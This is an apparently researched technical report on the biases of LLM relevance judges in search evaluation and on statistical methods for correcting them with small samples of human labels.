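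Agreement with human labels was an unreliable guide to this weakness. Across all combinations of model and prompt, judges with a higher Cohen's κ usually made smaller errors on stuffed passages (correlation −0.68). But judges given the simplest prompt did well on κ and were much easier to fool than those given other prompts.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of a query's words separately from the effect of its meaning. They took passages that both people and the model had graded irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using "goldfish" or "grow", another listed those two words as an example of word grouping, and a third repeated the query. Adding the answer usually raised the grade to 1 or 2 and rarely to 3. Repeating the query led Gemma-3-4B to grade most of the passages 3, higher than it usually graded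 those with the answer. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were much less affected.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier to grade one passage at a time, so they don't show how large the bonus would be for a current pairwise judge. Such a judge might detect the stuffing when comparing the passage with a real answer. The risk is still greater in search than in most uses of LLM judges. Many irrelevant candidates are in the pool only because a keyword search matched their words to the query, and website owners have a commercial reason to add such words.

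### Length and style

Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages without changing their meaning. All four judges gave lower grades to shortened passages. Lengthening raised the grades of poor passages but sometimes lowered those of very good ones. Changing sentences between active and passive voice made almost no difference.

Xu and colleagues tested pairwise judges on sets of 30 answers to a factual question. In each set, exactly five answers contained only true statements, and the other 25 mixed true and false ones. About half of the 30 also had authoritative-sounding additions with no content. The judges compared every pair in both orders, and the team fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the results.

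Even when every pair was judged, the five answers that Llama 3.1 8B scored highest included on average only half of the five best. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 56%. When two answers had equal content but one had empty additions, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the one with the additions. It also always preferred answers with Markdown formatting. But it penalised obvious padding, so it was responding to the appearance of substance and not to length alone.

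GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several other strong models found all five of the best answers. The team tested each of these models on only one to three sets, and checking simple facts is easier than judging relevance. Still, the result suggests that this bias is mainly a problem with cheap judges, which an evaluator is most likely to use for millions of comparisons.

### Text from the judge's own model family

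A judge may also favour text written by a related model. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers deserve to win. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, can be misleading. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered 194 prompts and judged pairs of answers, but no model judged its own text. By this measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had none, but these figures correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

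The better measure compares different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. Measured this way, all four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average effect was about 0.27 logits, or 47 Elo points, and it remained after the team controlled for human judgements of quality.

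Familiar wording may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges assigned such text about twice the probability per token, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This suggests that a judge could also favour human text that resembles its own, though it doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Evidence of self-preference in newer models is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own text, 9 disfavoured it and 3 did neither. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent preference of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for their own text disappeared when the study controlled for other differences. Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error, because a judge that can't solve a hard problem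 will often accept its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends checking whether the judge would accept another model's equally wrong answer as often.

Only one of these tests used search passages, and it found no such bias. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 human-written passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly lower grades, if anything. The result is hard to generalise from one rewriter and one judge, but it is more relevant to document labels than the studies of chatbot answers are.

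### When the ranker shares the judge's errors

Bias towards a related ranker is a more serious problem for search evaluation than bias towards a related writer. A relevance judge and a reranker both predict how well a document answers a query. Suppose both use the same language model, and this model overrates passages that repeat the query. The reranker puts those passages at the top, and the judge labels them relevant. A reranker without this weakness puts better passages at the top but gets a lower score. Researchers call this circular evaluation.

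Balog and colleagues tested for this bias by reordering the top 100 BM25 results for the 2019 TREC queries in several ways, including one that was perfect according to the human labels. The table gives nDCG@10 under the human labels and under labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Order of the passages | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
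| Pairwise reranking with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Under the LLM's labels, both rerankers beat a ranking that was perfect under the human labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM rankers. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because that ranking is perfect only under the original assessor's labels. Parry and colleagues' new annotations suggest that a second person's labels would lower its score too, but Balog and colleagues had no second set of human labels for comparison.

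*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) turned eight rerankers into judges and had each one evaluate BM25 and all eight rerankers, including itself. Each judge tended to give its own reranker the highest score, which is almost inevitable when the same model produces both the labels and the ranking. The next-highest scores went to rerankers of the same family. For example, RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B each placed itself first and the other second.

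These judges matched human labels at least as well as UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases. Rank1-14B, a reranker that reasons before it answers, ranked the systems submitted to the 2023 TREC track with a τ of 0.91 on one common measure, compared with 0.85 for UMBRELA. A high τ on past systems therefore doesn't show that a judge will be fair to a new system that resembles the judge.

### Clarke and Dietz's case against replacing human labels

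Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute the conclusion that Upadhyay and colleagues drew from the 2024 TREC track. Part of their evidence comes from runs that team WaterlooClarke submitted to that track.

The team designed one run, uwc1, to exploit LLM labels. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had an LLM compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. They ordered the passages by these pairwise preferences and used the grades to break ties. The run came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. A different prompt for the same model was enough to exploit UMBRELA's labels, so the team did not need UMBRELA's own prompt.

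Reranking with an LLM judge can also bring a real improvement. For a second run, uwc2, the team used LLM grades to reorder a baseline system's results, which raised the baseline from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th under human labels. The human labels covered only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz accept that some differences between the two rankings may be due to chance.

They then simulated every team using the judge by reordering each submitted run according to UMBRELA's labels and evaluating it with the same labels. Twelve systems scored an nDCG above 0.95, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top 60 systems, Kendall's τ between the system rankings from the two sets of labels fell from about 0.85 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40.

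The inflated scores are more convincing evidence than the drop in τ. With five systems, a τ of −0.40 means that 7 of 10 pairs were in the opposite order. The reordering had also made the systems so similar that even two human assessors might disagree about which was best. The simulation is also a worst case, because the systems used the same labels they were later scored against. A system built on another model would share only some of the judge's errors.

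Clarke and Dietz's argument doesn't depend on how large the effect was in 2024. They say that an LLM's relevance labels are the output of another ranking method, and that only people can decide whether a document is useful to people. If developers know which judge will score their systems, the easiest way to score well is to build it into them. As more developers train on LLM labels or add LLM rerankers, agreement will then be weaker than it was on past systems, even if nobody intends to cheat.

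Human labels also have quirks that a system can learn from training data, but a developer can't run the human assessor inside the search engine for every new query. The argument is therefore strongest when developers know the judge and will reuse the public benchmark for years, and much weaker for a private comparison of systems unrelated to the judge.

### Filling gaps in human labels

Keeping the existing human labels and using an LLM only for unlabelled documents can be less fair to the systems being evaluated than replacing every label, although it seems safer.

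Using a lenient judge only to fill gaps in human labels can favour the system with more gaps. Suppose two systems each return five relevant documents in their top ten. People have labelled all ten from the old system but only six from the new one, and two of the new system's four unlabelled documents are relevant. A judge that accepts every relevant document and half of the irrelevant ones would accept three of those four, so the new system would appear to have six relevant documents and the old one five. If the same judge had labelled everything, both systems would have scored 7.5 on average, which is too high but still a tie.

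In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues tested this on 28 runs from a 2023 TREC track on conversational search. For each run, they removed the labels for passages that no other run had returned, filled the gaps with LLM labels, and measured how far the run moved from its original rank. With GPT-3.5, runs with more gaps in their top ten moved further. GPT-3.5 graded more generously than people, so it tended to favour new runs, whereas a strict judge would penalise them. With a Llama model, most runs stayed close to their original rank, however many gaps they had.

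When GPT-3.5 relabelled every passage, the resulting system rankings correlated with those from human labels at a τ of 0.80 to 0.93 for most prompts and nDCG-based measures. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to relabel the whole pool with one judge instead of mixing human and LLM labels. Similarly, evaluators using pairwise scores should compare a new document with those already in the set. Relabelling everything removes the unfairness of using two standards, but not the judge's bias towards passages that contain query words or towards rankers related to the judge.

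### Why rankings of models can survive a biased judge

Despite these biases, scores from pairwise comparisons can come close to the truth. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better*, using five benchmarks where every question has a known answer. The judge saw two models' answers, but not the correct answer, and picked the one it was more confident in. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results and compared its ranking of the models with their ranking by true accuracy.

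When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, was the judge, the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. gpt-oss-20b itself answers only 4.9% of them correctly. The next table gives Kendall's τ with the accuracy ranking for Bradley–Terry scores and for a judge that marked each answer right or wrong.

| Judge | Pairwise, four benchmarks | Grading, four benchmarks | Pairwise, SimpleQA | Grading, SimpleQA |
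|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 0.51 to 0.91 | −0.09 to 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Comparison was more robust than grading when the judge was weak, most clearly with phi-4, but it was no better on average with o3 or gpt-oss-120b. A judge can also be too weak for comparison, since phi-4's comparisons on SimpleQA put only 58% of model pairs in the right order.

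Surprisingly, correcting for answer length and formatting barely changed the rankings, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of the comparisons, so the judge had to decide on something other than correctness. One such cue was echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for a model continuing after its final answer and repeating itself. They added echo to one answer in pairs from a benchmark of reasoning tasks. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the first answer's chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. Echo had no clear effect when only one answer was right.

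Penalising echo helped the ranking because models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate. This bias might stop helping if developers trained their models to win comparisons, which the study didn't test.

A model's rating also averages over many questions, while a document's score depends on one text judged for one query. Suppose the judge's bias towards a particular answer has a standard deviation of 200 Elo points and varies independently from question to question. Over 500 questions, the bias would shift a model's rating by only about 200/√500, or 9 points. Remeli and Hardt's rankings used between 126 and 4,583 questions per benchmark. For a document's score, the standard deviation would remain 200 points, however many other documents it is compared with.

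Errors that favour no system can still average out when an evaluator compares search systems over many queries. They are less likely to average out in training, because a reranker can pick up on the text feature that raised the scores. If long passages score too high for thousands of queries, the reranker will learn to prefer long passages.

### Adding bias terms to the Bradley–Terry model

An evaluator can try to estimate the bias and subtract it. The usual method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

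$$P(i\text{ beats }j\mid i\text{ comes first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[s_i-s_j+c(x_i-x_j)+\kappa]}}$$

Here $x_i$ measures a feature such as length, $c$ is the judge's preference for it, and $\kappa$ (not Cohen's κ) is the logarithm of the earlier $\gamma$, the advantage of coming first. Showing the judge the same pair in both orders makes it possible to estimate $\kappa$.

Comparisons can't reveal the bias coefficient $c$ when each document has its own score and a fixed value of $x_i$. Xu and colleagues proved this by showing that adding $\delta x_i$ to every score and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. In the example of A and B, the verdicts fit equally well if the judge is unbiased and B is 100 points more relevant, or if A is 100 points more relevant and the judge gives B a 200-point bonus. In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about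 $c$, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Fitting with regularisation still gives a value for $c$, but it amounts to assuming that relevance is unrelated to the feature and treating any connection in the scores as bias. In Xu and colleagues' sets of true and false statements, this assumption was correct by design, and with the correction five cheap judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best five answers. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. Relevant passages often contain the query's words, so removing everything associated with those words from the scores would probably remove some real relevance.

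Bias terms work better for models than for documents, because a model's answers vary in length while a document's length is fixed. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted bias terms to GPT-4's judgements of chatbot answers in MT-Bench. One standard deviation of extra length added 0.16 logits, or 28 Elo points, and coming from GPT-4's own family added 0.41 logits, or 71 points. The corrections changed the order of about 10% of chatbot pairs. Katoch and colleagues did not check whether the corrected order was closer to human judgement.

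The family estimate is much less reliable than the length estimate. With a single judge, a chatbot either always or never belongs to the judge's family, so the comparisons can't separate favouritism from ability. Remeli and Hardt corrected for self-preference in the same way, so the small change they found is weak evidence of how large the self-preference was. Their high correlations with true accuracy are better evidence that it did little harm. Using judges from several families would help, because the same text would then get the family bonus from one judge but not the others, although this wouldn't detect a preference that all the judges share.

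An evaluator can measure length and formatting bias by making two versions of some documents, one plain and one elaborate, with the same content. Both versions are equally relevant, so any preference between them measures the bias. If the judge picks the elaborate version 76% of the time, its bonus is 200 Elo points, which the evaluator can subtract from the scores of similar documents. Xu and colleagues confirmed that this design makes $c$ measurable. The method assumes that the rewriting leaves relevance unchanged and that the bonus is about the same for every document.

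Each of these corrections works only if someone has thought of the feature and measured it. Comparing the LLM's judgements with human labels can also reveal errors that nobody suspected.

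## Checking and correcting the scores with a small human sample

A few hundred human labels, drawn at random, can show how often an LLM judge agrees with people. They can also correct averages based on its judgements, such as a search system's DCG@10 or the share of queries on which one system beats another.

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator should draw queries at random first, and then documents or pairs within each query. Judgements on the same query tend to be right or wrong together, for example when the judge misreads what the searcher wants. If $m$ pairs come from each query and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the measured agreement is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be for independent pairs. With ten pairs per query and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so 200 pairs from 20 queries give an estimate about as precise as 105 independent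 pairs would.

Within a query, it is worth labelling more of the close pairs, where judges make more mistakes, and more of the top documents, where mistakes affect nDCG@10 the most. The evaluator then has to weight each label by one over the probability of drawing it. Suppose a judge has compared 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them close. People label 10% of the close pairs and 2% of the rest, and agree with the judge on 65% of the close pairs and 90% of the others. The unweighted agreement is 274 out of 360, or 76%. But each close pair in the sample represents 10 pairs and each of the others represents 50, so the estimated agreement over all 10,000 is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 90% = 85%.

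*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* uses the same weights for leaderboards where earlier votes decide which models are compared next. Without these weights, the pairs compared most often would have the most influence on the Bradley–Terry fit, which can change the ranking if preferences don't fit on one scale.

The judge's grades can help plan the sample. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, grouped documents by the grade an LLM had given them and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. They stopped when the 95% margin of error was below 0.05. This took up to 85% fewer human labels than simple random sampling to estimate Cohen's κ or the average error in the grades. For all three models and all three collections, the grade was a better predictor of whether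 the LLM was right than its token probabilities were. An evaluator could group pairs by the gap between their two scores, though the study didn't test this. The stopping rule also needs a minimum sample size, because the estimated margin is zero if the first few labels all match.

*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) uses the judge's relevance probabilities to choose which documents people label, then uses those labels to calibrate the judge's probabilities for the remaining documents. For an audit, the sample should include some randomly chosen documents, because a sample of only uncertain cases would miss mistakes the judge made with high confidence.

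At least two people should label each pair, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. Suppose they agree with each other on 85% of pairs, and the judge agrees with each of them on 78%. If each person departs from the consensus independently, each person matches it on about 92% of pairs and the judge matches it on about 83%. So part of the judge's apparent error comes from inconsistency between people.

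### How many labels

The 95% margin of error for an agreement rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a judge agrees with people on 78% of 200 pairs, as in SABER-Math, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, so the interval is about 72% to 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so 800 pairs would give about 75% to 81%. A hundred labels are too few to distinguish a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time from one that agrees 82% of the time, but they are usually enough to identify one that agrees only 60% of the time.

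Pairs that reuse the same texts give less precision than the same number of pairs made from different texts. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, formed 111,400 pairs from 480 labelled chatbot answers, and warns that the usual formula would greatly overstate the precision because each answer recurs in so many pairs.

Agreement on single items doesn't guarantee a sound ranking of systems, so Fernandes and colleagues recommend also testing an LLM on the whole task it will be used for.

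### Prediction-powered correction

Suppose a judge compares the top results of systems X and Y on 10,000 queries, and X wins 62% of the comparisons. People make the same comparison on 200 of those queries, drawn at random. On these 200, X's win rate is 61% according to the judge and 56% according to people. The judge's figure is 5 points higher, so the corrected win rate for all 10,000 queries is 0.62 + (0.56 − 0.61) = 0.57.

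This is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. With $J_i$ as the judge's result on item $i$ and $H_i$ as the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-J_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of items the judge has labelled and $n$ the number that people have labelled. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the population the evaluator wants to measure.

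A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{H-J}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_J}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{H-J}$ is the variance of the human-minus-judge difference and $\sigma^2_J$ is the variance of the judge's results. With 10,000 judged queries, the second term is tiny, and the precision depends almost entirely on how often the judge and people disagree. A later version multiplies every $J_i$ by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the error. The table gives standard errors for the example, in percentage points, with 200 human labels.

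| Judge agrees with people | Human labels only | Corrected, $\lambda=1$ | Corrected, best $\lambda$ | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 220 |
| 78% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 285 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 535 |

A judge with 78% agreement therefore adds the equivalent of only about 85 human labels, and judging more queries would hardly change that. At 65% agreement, giving the judge full weight is worse than ignoring it. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* reports that dividing the items into groups first gives considerably better estimates, which helps when the judge is more reliable on some kinds of item than others.

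### Correcting search metrics

*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) applied the correction to documents. It used search result grades from Flan-UL2, an open model, to estimate the DCG@10 of BM25. On queries from the TREC deep learning tracks, BM25 scored 8.25 with human labels and 12.93 with the LLM's, so the uncorrected estimate was more than 50% too high.

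The team repeated the experiment 500 times to see how often the 95% intervals contained the true value. Prediction-powered intervals reached the 95% target with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries on the deep learning data and fewer than 40 on Robust04, an older TREC collection. Bootstrapping the human labels alone needed at least 40 queries on the deep learning data and still fell slightly short with 100 on Robust04. But the prediction-powered intervals were no narrower than the bootstrap intervals on Robust04, and they were wider on the deep learning data. The team gave the judge full weight, so a better choice of $\lambda$ might have helped.

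Conformal risk control gave narrower intervals and also works for a single query. It starts from the judge's probability for each grade. If a judge gives grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected grade is 1.2. Removing 0.2 of the probability from the lowest grades and rescaling the rest gives an optimistic grade of 1.5, and removing it from the highest grades gives a pessimistic 0.88. The method uses the human-labelled queries to find how much probability to remove so that the resulting range of DCG@10 contains the human value at least 95% of the time. This took up to 30 labelled queries on the deep learning data and up to 50 on Robust04. The method assumes that the labelled queries come from the same distribution as the rest.

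*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts the correction to precision over the first $K$ results (Precision@K). A shorter account, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), reports results on ESCI, a product search benchmark, with 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 judged by an LLM. Judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error of Precision@4 from 4.45 to 3.50 and cost $946. Those from Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 and cost $79.

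The savings are smaller than they look. Since the error falls with the square root of the sample size, Sonnet's judgements reduced it by as much as labelling about 18 more queries by hand would have. Each query has four results to label, so at the 25 cents per judgement that Faggioli and colleagues cite, people could have labelled those queries for about $18. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries worked nearly as well as 60,000, which would bring Sonnet's cost down to about $47, still more than the human labels. The correction makes more sense when the labelling has to be done by expensive experts.

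Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 LLM judgements. A test on real users confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

### Rankings with honest uncertainty

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses corrected win rates to give each model a rank-set, the range of positions it could plausibly hold. In a ranking of twelve models, one that is clearly worse than two others and clearly better than five has a rank-set from 3 to 7.

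The test used 12 chatbots and 6,336 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with the ranking from all the human votes as the reference. When GPT-4 made the comparisons alone, its rank-sets were narrow, but the most likely position was wrong for 7 of the 12 chatbots. Correcting GPT-4's results with human votes on 990 of the comparisons reduced this to 3. The corrected results from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were better than those from the 990 human votes alone, but the corrected results from GPT-3.5 were not.

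The rank-sets contain all the true positions with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but only for large samples. Chatzi and colleagues also assume that the queries and votes are independent draws from fixed distributions and that people vote honestly. The method doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, because it uses win rates rather than Bradley–Terry scores.

Human votes can leave rankings very uncertain, even on a large leaderboard. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank-set from 1 to 29. The paper combines the correction with inverse-probability weights and chooses a separate $\lambda$ for each pair of models. In its simulations, this method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

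### Converting verdicts into calibrated probabilities

Another approach is to learn what the judge's output means before averaging it. Sood fits a curve to a small labelled sample, giving the probability of a human preference for A when the judge's score for A exceeds its score for B by $z$:

$$m(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

The estimated win rate is the average of $m(z)$ over all the judged pairs. It converges to the true win rate if the evaluator fits the curve on separate data and the curve is correct for the pairs being scored. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the curve to be correct for those pairs, because it measures the remaining error directly. Sood warns that the margin of error must include the uncertainty in the curve.

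Sood's test used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 in place of people, so it doesn't measure agreement with humans. The judge gave 61% of answers exactly 0.85 out of 1. When its scores for two answers differed, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time. He concludes that the judge is more useful for comparing answers than for measuring their quality.

The evidence for that is thin for pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge was right on 22 (85%) of the 26 such pairs without a tie. But 18 of the 26 involved a model told to be unhelpful, and the judge got all of those right. It was right on four of the other eight.

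In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) put calibrated probabilities into a Bradley–Terry fit. Eight open models acted as judges, scoring pairs of chatbot answers on six criteria, in both orders. For each judge, the team used human votes to fit the same kind of curve that Sood used. With $\beta=0.5$, an average lead of 1 point out of 10 gives the higher-scoring answer a 62% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 4 points gives it 88%. To test the ratings, the team took each of 55 chatbots in turn, fitted the curve without votes involving that chatbot, and compared its LLM-based Elo rating with its human-based one.

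Ratings computed from only wins, losses and ties were off by 45.9 Elo points on average. Using calibrated probabilities reduced the error to 17.9 points. The order of the chatbots barely changed, and the rank correlation with the human ratings moved by at most 0.012 for any judge. The uncalibrated ratings were mostly in the right order but too spread out, with strong chatbots rated too high and weak ones too low.

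Most of the improvement seems to come from shrinking the scale, although Kargi and Salinas attribute it to information about which verdicts were close. When they counted every win as 0.75 instead of 1, regardless of the margin, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the calibrated probabilities, though they chose 0.75 with hindsight.

### Conformal intervals

Kargi and Salinas also give each rating an interval, using a method called split conformal prediction.

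1. Take 27 chatbots with both human and LLM-based ratings.
2. For each one, divide the gap between the two ratings by the bootstrap standard error of the LLM-based rating.
3. Sort the 27 results and take the 26th smallest, which is the right position for 90% intervals.
4. For a new chatbot, multiply that number by its own standard error, and add and subtract the result from its rating.

If the 26th value is 2.5 and the new chatbot's standard error is 15, the interval is ±37.5 points. Unlike an ordinary bootstrap interval, this one allows for disagreement between the judge and people, because the gaps in step 2 include that disagreement. In the tests, 92% to 96% of the intervals contained the human rating, depending on the judge, and their median width was 74 to 143 points. Without calibrated probabilities, the median width was 132 to 261 points.

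The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new chatbot could equally well have been one of the 27. It also holds only on average over new chatbots, so the intervals may fail more often for a particular kind of chatbot. When the team reused the multiplier from one set of Arena votes, coverage fell from the intended 90% to 71% on a newer set and 82% on French votes. Recalculating the multiplier with human ratings from the new data raised both to about 94%. The curve transferred well for the five judges in this test, so new data may need new intervals even when the ratings are still accurate.

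### Accepting only the safer verdicts

An evaluator can also limit the error rate of individual verdicts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, let the judge abstain when its preference, averaged over both orders, is too close to 50%. They use human-labelled pairs to set the cut-off. If the evaluator accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, the program uses the loosest cut-off for which

$$\text{wrong verdicts}\le\alpha\times\text{accepted verdicts}-1$$

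With an error limit of 10% and 200 accepted verdicts in the labelled set, up to 19 of those verdicts can be wrong. This is 10% of 200, minus 1 to allow for the difference between the labelled sample and new data.

The team tested four open models on chatbot answers, using 1,000 labelled pairs to set each cut-off and another 1,000 to test it. When the models judged every pair, they were wrong on 12% to 27%. With the 10% limit, the accepted verdicts were wrong 9.7% to 9.9% of the time. The share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25% for the smallest model on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. Accepting all verdicts with a stated probability above 90% failed in most cases, with error rates of up to 25%.

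The guarantee again assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are exchangeable. It holds on average over repeated samples, so the error rate in a particular batch can exceed the limit. Badshah and colleagues left out pairs that people had called ties. Their method also needs the judge's token probabilities.

### What must change for documents

The studies of Elo ratings, rank-sets and abstention all used chatbots. With documents, the evaluator should sample and bootstrap whole queries.

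Prediction-powered inference should be used to correct a search system's score, not the scores of individual documents, because subtracting the judge's average error from every document would leave their order unchanged. To compare two systems, the evaluator can apply the formula to their difference in DCG@10 or nDCG@10 on each query. Suppose system X leads by 0.040 nDCG over 1,000 queries with the judge's labels. On 100 audited queries, X leads by 0.045 with the judge's labels and 0.010 with human ones. The corrected lead is 0.040 + (0.010 − 0.045) = 0.005. If the difference between the human and judge results has a standard deviation of 0.15 across queries, the margin of error is about ±0.03, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better.

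DCG requires human grades only for the documents that the systems return. For nDCG, people must also grade the other strong candidates, because the ideal order depends on them.

Correcting individual documents' scores takes more labels. A single curve like Sood's can shrink the gaps between scores, but it can't move a relevant document above one that the judge overrated because it repeats the query. Sood suggests adding features such as topic or length to the curve. Estimating a feature's effect on the win rate to within 10 percentage points could take about 190 labelled pairs with the feature and 190 without it. Rescaling each query's scores linearly to a range from 0 to 5 would also undo much of the benefit of calibrated probabilities, because it stretches the scores again.

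It is better to calibrate conformal intervals for document grades separately for the top documents. An evaluator could set the intervals from the gaps between predicted and human grades for one random document per audited query. But if only 10% of candidates are relevant, 90% intervals set this way could miss the human grade of every relevant document and still have the promised coverage.

SCOPE's cut-off has to be set on the same kinds of pairs it will filter. A cut-off set on random pairs would probably let through too many errors in the later rounds of a Swiss tournament, where the items in each pair are more closely matched. The evaluator should send the rejected pairs to people or record them as soft preferences instead of dropping them.

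On the audited queries, a new search system will return documents that nobody has graded. People have to grade those documents too, because the correction can't remove the LLM judge's errors if the judge's labels replace the missing human grades.
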